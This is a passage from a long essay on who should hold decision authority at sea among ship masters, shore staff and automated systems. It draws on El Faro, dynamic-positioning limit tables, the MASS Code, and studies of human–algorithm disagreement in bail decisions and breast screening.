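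Nobody ashore checked El Faro's route against the storm. The NTSB blamed the loss on the captain's failure to avoid the hurricane, but also cited poor oversight and inadequate safety management by the operator, TOTE. The NTSB's *Sinking of Cargo Vessel El Faro* (2017), a set of slides from the board's final meeting, lists support that could have helped the captain, including monitoring the ship, contacting it, and hiring a weather-routing service.

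Someone ashore with the latest forecast and a chart could have seen hours in advance that the ship and the storm were converging. That forecast would have been more recent but still imperfect, because the Coast Guard also found that the official forecasts behind the package later proved inaccurate. Newer data had already reached the ship, and the mates had read the danger correctly, but they lacked the authority to make the captain reconsider.

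The measures on the NTSB's slides would give the captain help and someone to argue with, but not a superior who could order him to turn. A captain who ignored two mates might also have ignored an adviser on the telephone. A firmer rule would let people ashore require more caution but never less. If a route came within a set distance of a forecast hurricane, for example, the master and a qualified person ashore would both have to agree before the ship continued, and either could insist on the longer route. The rule would exempt the master in immediate danger, because turning in heavy seas may be riskier than continuing, and SOLAS already protects that judgement.

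### Links, workload and commercial pressure

Anyone controlling a ship from shore depends on a data link. A short delay is seldom serious for a large ship, which moves only about 15 metres in two seconds at 15 knots. But if the link fails for five minutes, the ship travels more than a nautical mile at that speed with nobody ashore able to steer it. Under the MASS Code, the connection should survive any single failure, and a ship that loses it completely may have to enter a fallback state. Bad weather can weaken the link when the ship most needs help, so a protocol that gives the shore final authority must also name a person or system on board to take over.

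The claim that people ashore have more data is also weaker when they watch several ships. In the Norwegian system that Krogness describes, the screens normally show only the most critical information about each vessel, and switch to a full view of a vessel when it has a problem. Until then, the operator knows less about that ship than an officer on its bridge would.

Suppose that each ship needs an operator's full attention 2% of the time, at random moments. If one desk handles three ships all year, two or more will need attention at once for about 10 hours. With six ships the figure is about 50 hours, so doubling the fleet multiplies the overlap by about five. The true figures are probably higher, because fog and storms affect neighbouring ships together. The Code partly accounts for this. If a centre with approval for one ship adds a second, the flag state may have to review the assumptions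 behind the approval, and operators should be able to pass a ship's alerts to another desk.

Commercial pressure is the objection that worries seafarers most. Chubb was on the bridge of a loaded tanker at the height of Somali piracy when someone ashore asked the captain to change the voyage plan. The new route would save two days but pass through the high-risk part of the Gulf of Aden without guards. The caller told the captain that it was his decision, but in a tone that suggested he would lose his job at the next port if he refused, and the ship changed course.

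This is one man's recollection, but it shows how the shore can prevail without giving an order, and so without accepting any responsibility. Chubb argues that shore staff who take over part of the master's power to decide should also take on part of the responsibility, not that they should withdraw. A call from shore might have saved lives on the *El Faro*, but the one to the tanker put lives at risk. A company that wants only the first kind of call can give the task to someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on arrival times. The ISM Code already requires a "designated person" ashore with direct access to top management, and that person would be a natural choice. Recording the calls would also help, because a manager is less likely to hint at dismissal when an investigator may listen later.

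### How driverless cars use remote staff

Driverless taxis show how people ashore could help a ship without taking control of it. Waymo, which runs such taxis in several American cities, explained in 2024 that when a car meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones that may or may not close a lane, it can send a question and its camera images to a remote worker. The worker answers or suggests a path. The car's software treats the reply as one more piece of information, keeps driving, and does not have to follow the suggestion.

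A slow connection does less harm under this arrangement than if the worker were steering. The car can also usually stop and wait for an answer, though it may block traffic, whereas a ship drifting towards rocks cannot wait. The car's right to decline advice protects it only from mistakes that its own sensors can reveal. If the worker misreads the scene and the software has no contrary evidence, the car will probably follow the bad advice.

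The arrangement would suit a ship with its master on board. The centre could propose a new route, and the bridge would check it against the traffic and water depth, then accept it or decline with a reason. The centre would never control the rudder, so the two could not steer against each other.

The master of an uncrewed ship is ashore, so software that could reject an order from the control centre would have authority over the person in command. A company could still program the software to request confirmation of some orders, such as a turn towards a charted shoal, as long as it carried out the order when the master repeated it.

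## The view that authority should follow conditions agreed in advance

In the fourth view, the master, the machine and people ashore should each decide in the situations they handle best, with none having permanent priority. The people involved should agree in advance on the conditions under which authority passes from one to another.

### The case for agreed conditions

Any fixed ranking of master, machine and shore will be wrong in some situations. A rule that put the machine first would have saved both aircraft at Überlingen, but on the 737 MAX the machine was wrong and the pilots were right. It's often possible to predict which will do better in a given situation. A machine does better when only seconds remain and its sensors agree, and people ashore do better when there are hours to compare forecasts.

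Supporters also argue that people make better rules before an emergency than during one. Beforehand, they are not tired or frightened, they do not know whether a particular limit will make them lose a day's work next month, and they can consult engineers and rehearse the handover. During the emergency, an officer only has to notice that the ship has passed a limit, which is easier than weighing the whole situation, and can point to the agreement if a manager complains.

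This view can include the other three. The aviation rule, for example, gives the machine priority only from the time a resolution advisory is issued until the conflict is over.

### How dynamic positioning uses a table of limits

Offshore vessels have worked this way for decades. A drillship in deep water often holds its place by dynamic positioning (DP), in which computers run the thrusters to keep the vessel at a target position. A long pipe, the riser, connects the ship to the well. If the ship drifts too far, it can damage the riser or the well, so the crew may have to disconnect. Disconnecting interrupts expensive work, and the crew and the client can easily disagree about when it is necessary.

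The UK Department of Energy's March 1982 guidance for such drilling already included limits specific to each well, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Well-specific guidelines adopted for dynamic positioning*. The modern version is a table called the activity-specific operating guidelines, explained in *IN 1618* (2022) by the International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), a trade body for offshore contractors. The table sets limits for the vessel's equipment, its performance and the weather, and should differ for each type of work and each location. Each limit leads to a coloured state that requires an action.

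The actions in the table below come from a drilling rig example in the U.S. Coast Guard's *DP Operations Guidance*. The distances are invented to show how one row works.

| State | Distance from the target | Required action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Under 10 metres | Continue normal operations |
| Blue (advisory) | 10 to 20 metres | Inform the master, the driller, the client and others, and assess the risk |
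| Yellow | 20 to 40 metres | Halt operations and prepare to disconnect |
| Red | 40 metres or more | Start the emergency disconnect |

The planners set the red limit by working backwards from the damage they want to avoid. Suppose the riser can tolerate an offset of 80 metres, and the rig took 50 seconds to disconnect in a test at the surface. The Coast Guard's example adds a safety margin of 10 seconds, for a total of one minute. If the rig could drift at 1.2 knots, it would move 37 metres in that minute, so the crew would have to start disconnecting before the rig was more than 43 metres from the target. The planners round this down to 40. The yellow limit at 20 metres gives the crew about half a minute more to prepare at that drift speed.

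Other rows work similarly for power, thrusters and wind. Some of them require action before anything has visibly gone wrong. For example, if one of four generators stops, the vessel may still hold its position perfectly but may no longer be able to withstand a second failure, so the table can require the yellow state.

Authority changes with the colour. In the green state, the client's work can proceed as planned. In the blue state, the people in charge consult one another. In the yellow and red states, the operator at the DP desk can act without first persuading the client. IMCA acknowledges that conflict can arise between the crew and the client that has chartered the vessel, and it wants the operator to be able to act independently "without any fear of recriminations". The master, the chief engineer, the senior watchkeepers and the DP operators should therefore sign the table, and the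 client should indicate its agreement.

The arrangement fits well with the master's legal authority because the table sets only a minimum level of caution. A master who is worried about the weather can halt the work even in the green state.

### Whether crews stopped when the table required it

The procedure worked as intended on one drillship. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Drill Down, Issue #8* (2016) describes a crew that was about to pump cement into a well. The guidelines required the blue state from the start because losing position during that job would have been especially dangerous. In the evening the wind rose to a sustained 55 knots with gusts of 65. The ship's leaders met on the bridge, changed to yellow, started all the generators and halted the cementing. Gusts later approached 100 knots, and the ship stayed in yellow for several hours until the wind dropped.

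A mobile drilling unit working next to a platform did worse, according to IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 02-24* (2024). The unit's engineers asked the bridge to stop one of four thrusters so they could investigate a noisy cooling pump. Any loss of DP equipment should have triggered the yellow state, and the master should have stopped work and left the 500-metre safety zone around the platform, but the unit stayed. About half an hour later, a power failure stopped two more thrusters, and the operators held position on the last one while the crew disconnected. The same power system failed again as the unit was leaving.

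In a third case, the bridge crew followed the table but the engineers did not. IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 04/23* (2023) describes a vessel that was operating an underwater robot beside an oil platform when one of its four generators failed. The crew changed to yellow, recalled the robot and began to move away. The guidelines prohibited restarting failed machinery until the vessel was in a safe position, but the engineers thought they had found the fault and reconnected the generator. This blacked out half the power system while the vessel was still inside the safety zone.

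IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 04/21* (2021) describes the hardest case to judge. A drilling vessel connected to a well in 2,000 metres of water had to turn 180 degrees in a strong current. The bow thrusters reached full power and the vessel slid sideways. It passed the red limit of 40 metres, where the guidelines required the crew to disconnect, and got to 42 metres before returning to position.

The crew may have judged this correctly. The vessel was moving at only 0.3 knots and slowing when it reached the limit. At that speed it would have drifted about 9 metres in a minute, far less than the 37 metres in the worked example. But the bow thrusters had already reached full power during the turn, so a stronger current might have carried the vessel further. A limit that combined distance with speed would have distinguished a vessel that was slowing from one that was drifting out of control. IMCA's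 committee thought the planners should have anticipated the loss of position and considered securing the well work before the turn.

These cases do not show how often crews obeyed the table. IMCA's *News in brief from the DP Committee* (2025) counts 227 reported events by mid-December 2025, of which 67 were incidents, the most serious category, but it does not count the times crews obeyed the table or the hours vessels worked without trouble. The reports behind such counts can also lack detail. IMCA (2022) noted that it was unclear in one power failure whether the vessel had guidelines at all, or whether the crew was following them. The radar study of TCAS, by contrast, could compare each instruction with what the pilot did.

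IMCA listed human action as the main cause of none of the 124 events reported for 2021, but as the secondary or root cause of 37, more than any other category. The drilling unit fits this pattern, since a worn pump started the trouble and the decision to stay made it dangerous.

### Inagaki's theory of trading authority

The DP table mostly divides authority among people. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese researcher on human–machine systems, worked out a similar idea for dividing it between a human and a computer. Inagaki distinguishes sharing control, when both work on a task at the same time, from trading it, when one hands the task to the other. Under what Inagaki calls situation-adaptive autonomy, the computer may take authority without asking the human if the situation requires it.

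Inagaki's main example is an engine failure during take-off. Before each flight, the crew determine a decision speed, called V1. If they begin to brake at or below V1, the aircraft can stop on the runway. Above V1, they should normally continue the take-off, because the aircraft can climb on the remaining engines but may not be able to stop in time. The engine-failure warning may be false, so the pilots have a reason to check it.

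In *Situation-adaptive autonomy for time-critical takeoff decisions* (2000), Inagaki used a probability model to analyse who should decide whether to abort a takeoff after a warning. He concluded that the pilot should decide when the aircraft is well below V1, the highest speed at which a takeoff can be safely aborted, because there is time to interpret the warning. Close to V1 the computer should decide, because a pilot who hesitates may start braking too late.

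As a rough example, suppose the aircraft gains 4 knots every second and the pilot needs two seconds to understand the warning and start braking. If the engine fails 20 knots below V1, the pilot starts braking 12 knots below V1. If the engine fails 3 knots below V1, the aircraft will be 5 knots above V1 when the pilot brakes, and may run off the end of the runway. A computer that reacted almost at once could still stop the aircraft safely. It would need authority only in the last 8 knots before V1, which the aircraft passes through in two seconds.

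This gives the conditional view a method for calculating where the machine's authority should begin, which the DP table lacks. The designer needs to know the last moment at which an action will work and how long a person takes to choose it. The machine decides only when the time left before that moment is too short for a person to choose.

The method is only as reliable as those two figures. Airlines can calculate V1 for each take-off from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. At sea, the last useful moment to turn also depends on what the other ship does, which nobody can know before departure. The theory also assumes that the computer can make the decision well. A computer that monitors only the engines would not detect an obstacle on the runway or smoke in the cabin. Airlines still leave the decision to their pilots, so Inagaki's result is a theoretical argument based on a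 model and does not describe current practice.

### The MASS Code's envelope and fallback states

The MASS Code applies the same idea to a whole ship. IMO expects the operational envelope to cover the area of operation (including its traffic and data coverage), the environmental limits, the limits for each mode of operation, and the division of tasks between humans and systems. Each autonomous or remotely operated system also has its own narrower limits, such as a maximum wind speed, which are called its operational design domain. The system should be able to detect whether it is still within these limits.

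When something goes wrong, the ship moves through up to three stages. Suppose its cameras are approved only for visibility above two miles, and fog takes them outside that domain. If the envelope allows the ship to continue slowly on radar with an officer on the bridge, the ship is in a degraded state and may carry on. If no officer can get to the bridge, the ship leaves its envelope and should enter a fallback state, such as holding its position away from traffic. If the engine then fails and the ship drifts towards the coast, the fallback state no longer keeps it safe, and the company's contingency plan takes effect, which might be to anchor and call a tug.

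Designers have to define a ship's fallback states in advance, test them, and show that they avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment. A ship may need several independent fallback states, since holding position is sensible in the open sea but dangerous in a shipping lane. The ship should also notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state.

A company's description of how its ship will operate should set out the criteria for changing from one mode to another. It should also identify which human or software agent performs each function, who supervises it, and where they are. The company could include a complete table of authority, but IMO does not supply the limits.

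The Code is more permissive than the DP guidelines in one respect. It counts a degraded state as part of normal operation, so a ship that has lost one layer of protection may continue as long as it stays within its envelope. The drilling unit that had stopped one thruster could have counted as operating normally for half an hour, even though its guidelines required it to leave. A flag state can prevent this by approving an envelope only if it excludes any state in which one more failure would endanger the ship.

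The DP table also relies on a safe fallback, which a ship under way often lacks. A drilling vessel that reaches a limit can usually stop work and leave, and the loss falls mainly on the client. A container ship in a busy strait has no equally safe option, because stopping, turning and holding course may each endanger somebody. Conditions can still determine who decides there, but the fallback will protect the ship less reliably than disconnecting protects a drillship.

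### The conditional unmanned bridge

The partners in a study that began in June 2026 will have to put numbers on these ideas. The shipowner Polaris Shipping, Avikus, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and ABS agreed to develop a concept for leaving the bridge of a very large ore carrier empty during parts of an ocean voyage. According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), this would be allowed only under defined low-risk conditions. The ship would still have a crew, and the officers would presumably return to the bridge once those conditions no longer held.

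Polaris will use data from its own ships, including how long crews take to respond, to set the boundary between human and automated operation. Avikus will define how the navigation system should work, the shipbuilder will identify changes to the ship, and ABS will assess safety and look for conflicts with existing rules. One obvious conflict is with Rule 5 of COLREG, which requires a proper look-out by sight and hearing at all times. The partners have agreed only to study the concept and have not yet announced any limits.

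An ore carrier suits the idea because it spends so much time in the open ocean, where traffic is light. Many of the boundaries will be predictable. If the ship is due to reach a busy strait at four in the morning, for example, the planners can arrange for an officer to take over at three. Boundaries that move are harder to handle, such as those caused by fog, a failing radar or an unexpected fishing fleet. The system then has to call the officer early enough for someone who may be asleep to reach the bridge and understand the traffic. If it calls too early, it will wake people several times a night for ships that would have passed safely, and they may start to ignore it.

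The human response time is therefore the most important number in the study, and the partners rightly plan to measure it. But response times from today's ships come mostly from officers who are already on watch or expect a call from a colleague. Response times could be quite different in the first weeks with an empty bridge.

### Who should take over

A condition can require the machine to give up control without specifying who should take over. If a ship has both a crew on board and operators ashore who can control it remotely, there are at least two possible recipients. Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2025) studied ships of this kind in *Exploring the MASS-DoA2 control-switching mechanism*. They reviewed guidelines for autonomous ships and identified 11 kinds of situation in which control should switch, along with who should take over in each and by what steps. They also set an order of priority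 among the crew, the shore operator and the navigation system, and used a questionnaire for captains and researchers to develop a framework for switching control.

The order of priority matters because two parties may both be able to take over, and might both try, as when the shore operator and the officer on board respond to the same alarm. The conditional view therefore still needs a ranking, although the conditions limit the situations in which the ranking applies.

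The study is better evidence of what professionals would accept than of what works. Organisations may borrow from one another's guidelines, so agreement among the guidelines is weaker support than agreement among independent findings. The captains and researchers were also answering a questionnaire, not handling an emergency. An experiment could give crews the same 11 situations in a simulator and compare the proposed order with a different one.

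### Conditions that nobody foresaw

One objection is that a table can cover only what the people who wrote it imagined. *Blackout and Weather-Driven EDS Incidents Underscore the Need for Stronger Operational Discipline* (2025), from the US offshore safety regulator BSEE, describes a drillship that was preparing to pump cement when a waterspout struck it. The latest forecast had not indicated such weather. The wind rose quickly to about 60 knots, the DP system could not hold the ship in position, and the crew started an emergency disconnect as the ship began to drift.

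Planners can cover many unforeseen causes by setting limits on effects, such as the ship's distance from its target position or its closest distance to another ship. A limit on distance from the target position works whether the cause is a waterspout, a current or a broken thruster. However, effects appear late, so a limit on drift may give less than a minute of warning, while a limit on forecast wind may give hours.

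Failures that the table's measurements conceal are more troublesome. In another case from IMCA's 2021 bulletin, a vessel in the North Sea was using four satellite receivers and two acoustic systems to measure its position. All four receivers relied on the same correction signal and dropped out together when it failed. Two gyrocompasses that took data from the receivers failed next, followed by the acoustic systems, which somebody had connected to those gyrocompasses during an earlier calibration without telling the operators. The computer then had to estimate the vessel's position from its own model. The crew changed to yellow and recalled their underwater robot, and no damage occurred. A row in the table that counted only the position sensors would have shown green until they failed.

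Crews can also add conditions as they learn. A vessel in IMCA's 2024 bulletin repeatedly lost its satellite positions because of solar activity, and once moved 30 metres out of control. The losses occurred regularly between about 18:30 and 22:45, so the crew carried out a risk assessment and suspended critical work during those hours. Few emergencies recur at such predictable times, but crews can use near misses like this to improve the table.

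### Confusion at the boundary

Every condition that transfers control creates a moment when people may not know who has it. The Australian offshore regulator, NOPSEMA (2021), reports that somebody on a drillship under British jurisdiction accidentally pressed a button twice and switched from automatic to manual positioning, so the ship lost position. The Nautical Institute describes a case in which the crew noticed the loss of position at once but took six minutes to realise that automatic positioning was off. They had to cut the drill pipe and disconnect from the well. The UK's Health and Safety Executive blamed the poor design of the controls.

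Changes of control can also happen away from the bridge. On a vessel working in a wind farm, an engineer investigating an alarm switched a thruster to local control, which removed it from the DP system. The engineer called to explain only after the operator on the bridge had seen it drop out. IMCA's committee concluded that the engineers should have been involved in writing the guidelines. The MASS Code's provision that both the ship and the centre should show where control lies would help in such cases if it also covers individual thrusters and engines.

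Conditions that hover around a limit can also cause confusion. If the machine must hand over control when the wind reaches 30 knots and may resume at 29, a gusty night could transfer control dozens of times. The remedy is to make the condition for resuming control stricter than the condition for handing it over. For example, the machine might resume only after the wind has stayed below 25 knots for half an hour. DP crews already do something similar when they leave failed machinery switched off until the vessel has moved away from the platform.

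Somebody also has to determine whether a condition has been met. This is easier with a distance of 40 metres than with terms like "low-risk" and "reasonable doubt", which are open to dispute. Whoever decides whether the situation is low-risk, the master or the software, has final authority. The conditional view is therefore a real alternative to the other three only to the extent that its conditions are measurable. On the drillship with the cement, people held a meeting to change the state, which worked because there was time during the storm to do so.

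### Limits under commercial pressure

Agreeing on conditions in advance does not stop crews from wanting to keep working. IMCA's 2024 bulletin describes a supply vessel transferring cargo beside a larger pipe-laying vessel. The larger vessel's thrusters were pushing water against the supply vessel. Ten minutes into the work, the supply vessel's master warned the other bridge that the supply vessel was using too much thrust to stay in position. The larger vessel's crew promised to reduce the wash, and the work continued. Fifteen minutes later the supply vessel lost a thruster and drifted away, and a container still on the crane's hook was dragged off its deck into the sea. IMCA found that "No-one stopped the job", although alarms had shown that the vessel was outside its limits.

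That vessel had no guidelines for transferring cargo between ships, so the master had to judge alone when to refuse. This supports the conditional view, since a written limit on thrust would have given the master a firmer basis for refusing than opinion. But the drilling unit beside the platform had a written limit and stayed anyway. IMCA does not establish that money was the reason in either case, and cites poor communication on the drilling unit.

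Pressure can also affect the table before anyone uses it. A client may persuade the planners to set the red limit at 50 metres instead of 40, even if it could not persuade a crew to ignore the limit. BSEE describes an offshore vessel that had inadequate guidelines, lost position, did not disconnect and pulled the cap off a well. IMCA also warns that charterers who add many instructions of their own can make the table ambiguous and cause the crew to hesitate at a critical moment.

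Polaris will face the same temptation with the unmanned bridge. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* lists saved labour hours among the system's possible benefits, and the saving grows with every hour that counts as low-risk under the conditions. Polaris will supply the data for the boundary and would gain from a generous one, so the independent review by ABS matters. Once the system is in service, the company could let any master tighten a limit during a voyage, but require everyone who agreed to the limit to sign again before anyone loosens it.

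## Who is right more often when human and machine disagree

A company that decides in advance whether the officer or the software should prevail has to guess which will be right. Overall accuracy, which a manufacturer can measure by running its software through thousands of simulated encounters, is a poor guide because the protocol applies only when the two disagree. A program that chooses correctly 99% of the time is right much less often in its disagreements with a good officer.

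### From overall accuracy to accuracy in disagreements

Suppose an officer and a program each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the ship must change course now. The officer is right with probability h and the program with probability m. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the probability of a mistake by the other.

With only two possible answers, they disagree whenever one is right and the other wrong. The officer alone is right with probability h(1 − m), and the program alone is right with probability m(1 − h). In a disagreement, the probability that the officer is right is therefore

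h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)]

If the officer is right 95% of the time and the program 99%, then 10,000 such questions would divide like this:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer right | 9,405 | 95 |
| Officer wrong | 495 | 5 |

The officer and the machine disagree 590 times, and the officer is right in 95 of those cases, or about 16%, despite being right 19 times out of 20 overall.

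In a yes-or-no choice, whoever is more accurate overall is also right in more of the disagreements, even if the errors are not independent. But overall accuracy alone is not enough to determine how much more often they are right, or who is right more often in a particular kind of disagreement. For example, radar misses many wooden boats near a fishing harbour. If the program's accuracy falls to 90% there while the officer's stays at 95%, and their errors are independent, the officer is right in 68% of disagreements. A company that knew only the overall figures would still give the program priority near the harbour, where the officer is more accurate.

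The formula suits questions of fact, such as whether there is a boat ahead. When the choice is between turning, slowing down and holding course, the officer and the program can disagree and both be wrong, or both be right, as when one would pass at two miles and the other at 1.4.

### When the cost of a mistake outweighs the odds

In the 590 disagreements, a ship that always followed the program would make 95 mistakes, and one that always followed the officer would make 495. Following the officer may still be better, because the two kinds of mistake can cause very different amounts of harm. It leads to less harm overall if wrongly following the program is more than 495/95, or about 5.2, times as harmful as wrongly following the officer.

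For example, suppose an officer wants to turn away from what may be an unlit boat, while the program detects nothing and recommends holding course. A needless turn would delay the ship by a few minutes, but hitting a boat could drown somebody. The second harm is far more than 5.2 times as bad as the first, so the ship should turn. If instead the program recommends turning and the officer sees nothing, the program's greater accuracy and the smaller harm of a needless turn both favour following the program.

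In this example, the calculation favours the cautious action, whether the human or the machine proposes it. It is less useful when neither action is clearly safer. A stand-on vessel that turns early may confuse the ship that was about to give way, and a turn near a shoal may be as dangerous as holding course.

### Errors that human and machine share

The table assumes that the officer and the program err independently, which likely overstates how often the officer is right when they disagree. Under that assumption, both are wrong only 5 times in 10,000. If half of the program's 100 errors coincided with the officer's, both would be wrong 50 times, and the officer would be right in only 10% of the disagreements. If all 100 coincided, the officer would never be right in a disagreement, and the ship would act on 100 errors that nobody had questioned.

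A position error shared by the officers and the navigation system put the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* aground near Nantucket on 10 June 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

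The NTSB found that the connection to the ship's GPS antenna had failed about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed and ignores wind and current. It chirped for about a second and showed "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen behind the main console.

The autopilot should have caught this error, because it calculated its own position and would sound an alarm if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres. But the autopilot and the GPS were both using dead reckoning, and the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995) explains that both calculations took their data from the same compass and speed log. The two positions were wrong by almost the same amount, so the alarm did not sound for more than 30 hours while wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest.

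The officers could have checked the GPS independently, but they plotted their hourly positions from it. The chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes because it appeared when and where he expected it from the GPS. The second officer never saw the next buoy, yet told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer did not act on any of these reports. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, showed the correct position when the officers checked it after the grounding.

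The master and the machine agreed, so a rule favouring either one would not have saved the ship. The lookouts had the conflicting evidence but no say in the decision. The same thing could happen today if an officer checked a program's advice against an electronic chart and both took their position from the same satellite receiver.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, criticise the board's treatment of the officers, citing research that people monitor automated systems poorly and come to trust reliable ones. If so, an officer's errors may depend more on the machine's errors the longer the machine works well.

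### Whether extra information makes the human right

Supporters of the master's authority argue that a person on the bridge has information the software lacks. Judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial are in a similar position, and economists have measured how well those judges use their extra information.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges also saw information the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charges and signs of mental illness. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

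Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so the researchers could not count who was right. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, they could compare strict and lenient judges instead. From this they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released as many people as each judge did but chosen which ones.

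Misconduct among the people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often, but seem to have made better use of the extra information. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants. A master who has just had a near miss with a fishing boat might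 similarly turn away from every faint radar echo for a week.

This is good evidence that extra information does not by itself make a human's override correct. It is weaker evidence about masters, because the judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, whereas a master can look out of the window and watch the situation develop.

A company would probably struggle to identify its best masters so that it could give only them the last word. Even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably who was good. A master who overrides the software a few times a year would provide far less data.

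People who follow a machine's recommendation are not always persuaded by it. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks this may be because the recommendations reduced the judges' liability for mistakes. A master who expects blame for overriding the software has the same incentive to follow it, so a low rate of overrides on a ship would not show that masters thought the software was right.

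### Whether people know when to defer

An officer with final authority can still defer to the program. Ideally, the officer would follow it when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong, and the two together would do better than either alone.

A human and a machine together seldom do better than the machine alone when the machine is the better of the two. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. On average, the combination did better than the human alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone.

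The average combines two opposite results. When the human was better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding the human reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. They cite one team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would have been right about 95% of the time, so people chose well between their own answer and the machine's. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 69%. On the same assumption, at least one would have been right about 88% of the time, but people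 often could not tell which.

If that is true at sea, the master should make the final decision only on questions that masters answer better than the software. This is only indirect support for the view that authority should depend on conditions. Just three of the experiments assigned the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

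Most of the tasks were also unlike navigation, and AI has improved a great deal since 2023. With better software, giving people the final decision would do harm in more tasks, unless they also became better at knowing when to defer.

Human and machine judgements can also be combined so that neither decides alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups that pooled the answers of several people and several AI models did best because people and AI made different kinds of errors. A ship's bridge at night may have only one officer and one program, so there is no majority when they disagree, but a second program with different sensors could break some ties.

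### When the software objects after the human has decided

Breast screening in Germany provides an unusually direct count of disagreements between radiologists and software. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, of whom 260,739 had their scans read by at least one radiologist using AI support. The radiologist first judged the scan without seeing where the software had found anything suspicious. If the radiologist called the scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

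The radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48%. Doctors then found 204 cancers among the women whose alerts were accepted. The software was therefore right in at least 9% of these disagreements. The true figure could be higher, because nobody yet knew how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

The system's alerts were worth having even though perhaps only one in eleven was right. A false alert leads to a second look and sometimes a further examination, while a missed cancer can be fatal, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of the system's value.

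In the opposite kind of disagreement, which occurred 8,032 times, the software labelled a scan normal but a human sent it on for discussion. Doctors found 20 cancers among these cases, about one in 400. The human flags were correct much less often than the software's, but following the software every time would have missed those 20 cancers. It would also have spared most of the 1,905 women doctors called back from this group an unnecessary examination.

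Eisemann and colleagues estimated that screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and often used it for the easier scans. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but a randomised trial would be more convincing. The counts of alerts and cancers do not depend on that correction.

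Disagreements can also be referred to another person. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a cancer screening service that added AI to the usual two human readers and had people review the cases it flagged. This process found additional cancers. An officer of the watch who disagrees with the software can do much the same by calling the master, if there is time.

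Accuracy measured in one place may not hold in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography software detected more cancers than the first human reader on 115,973 past scans from British clinics. When researchers ran the software on current scans at 12 sites, the data had shifted enough that they had to reset its threshold. Collision-avoidance software tested in Korean waters could likewise need new settings for the fishing boats off West Africa.

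### What is known about navigators

The share of collisions caused by human error is weak evidence about who is right more often when officers and machines disagree. Humans make the decisions on nearly all ships, so they will also make nearly all the mistakes, and accident records leave out the collisions that officers prevented. People often support automation at sea by claiming that human error causes most collisions, and Zhang and colleagues repeat an estimate of 89–96%.

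In the closest experiments, American psychologists gave people imperfect advice in a simplified collision-avoidance task. Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2020), in *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance*, first tested an aid that recommended whichever turn left the most room, and then one that also considered efficiency and procedure. Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Procedural Elements on Trust and Compliance*, used an aid that was right 87% of the time. They added the rules of the road to the aid because people had earlier been reluctant to follow advice that contradicted those rules. On a real ship this reluctance could be sensible, since the officer on the other ship expects everyone to follow the rules.

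*When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) reports a later experiment in which ships passed at safer distances when people followed the aid. Showing people how confident the aid was did not make them follow it more often or manoeuvre more safely. However, *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) found that people followed the aid more and performed better when instructions given beforehand described which features of the situation it considered.

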